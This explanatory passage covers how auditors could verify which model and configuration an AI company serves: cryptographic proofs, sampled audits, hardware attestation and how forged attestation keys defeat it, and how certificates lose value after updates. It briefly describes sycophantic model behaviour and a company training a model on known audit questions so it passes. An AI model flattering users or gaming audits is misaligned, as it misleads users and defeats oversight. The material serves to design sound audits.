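Producing a cryptographic proof for every chatbot answer is still impractical because it takes too much computation. A system called zkLLM, published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, a computation that normally takes less than a second. Researchers have since developed faster methods, but the leading commercial models are much larger.

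An auditor could instead demand proofs for a random sample. Suppose the company records a hash of every answer as it sends it, so that it can't change the answer later, and doesn't know which ones the auditor will pick. If it used the wrong model for 1% of answers, a sample of 500 would catch it with a probability of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Some processors can run a model in a sealed environment and sign a statement of which software they loaded, a process called attestation. In a 2024 test on Nvidia's H100 chips, using the sealed environment slowed typical language model queries by less than 7%. Apple already uses attestation in some of its AI services so that its devices send requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

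Attestation requires users to trust the chip maker and the hardware. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the secret signing keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, an attacker could forge attestations, including some for Nvidia's chips. The attack is impractical for most outsiders, but an AI company or its cloud provider already has physical access to the servers.

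Even perfect proof of the weights would not be enough, because a company can also change a model's behaviour by altering its hidden instructions or the information about the user that it places before each question. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, a short user profile was enough to make models more sycophantic. A useful certificate therefore has to cover the whole configuration, including instructions and memory features, and the proof has to show that the company used that configuration.

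### What a certificate is worth after an update

A certificate applies to one version of a model. Suppose, as before, that each update has a 20% chance of replacing the model with a fresh draw from all advisors. If the advisor passed the strict audit and nobody has tested it since, the user's confidence declines as follows:

| Updates since the audit | Chance that the advisor is honest | Chance that a plan it praises is good |
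|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 81% |
| 1 | 82% | 78% |
| 2 | 78% | 75% |
| 3 | 74% | 74% |

After the third update, a user who requires 75% confidence should no longer act on the advisor's praise. Confidence would fall faster if the company saved its more flattering changes until after the audit.

Auditing again after every update would prevent this. A yearly audit would probably have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Much of the work is automatic, so an auditor could repeat the tests within hours. But a company that had seen the test questions could train the next version to answer them well, so the auditor would need new questions each time.
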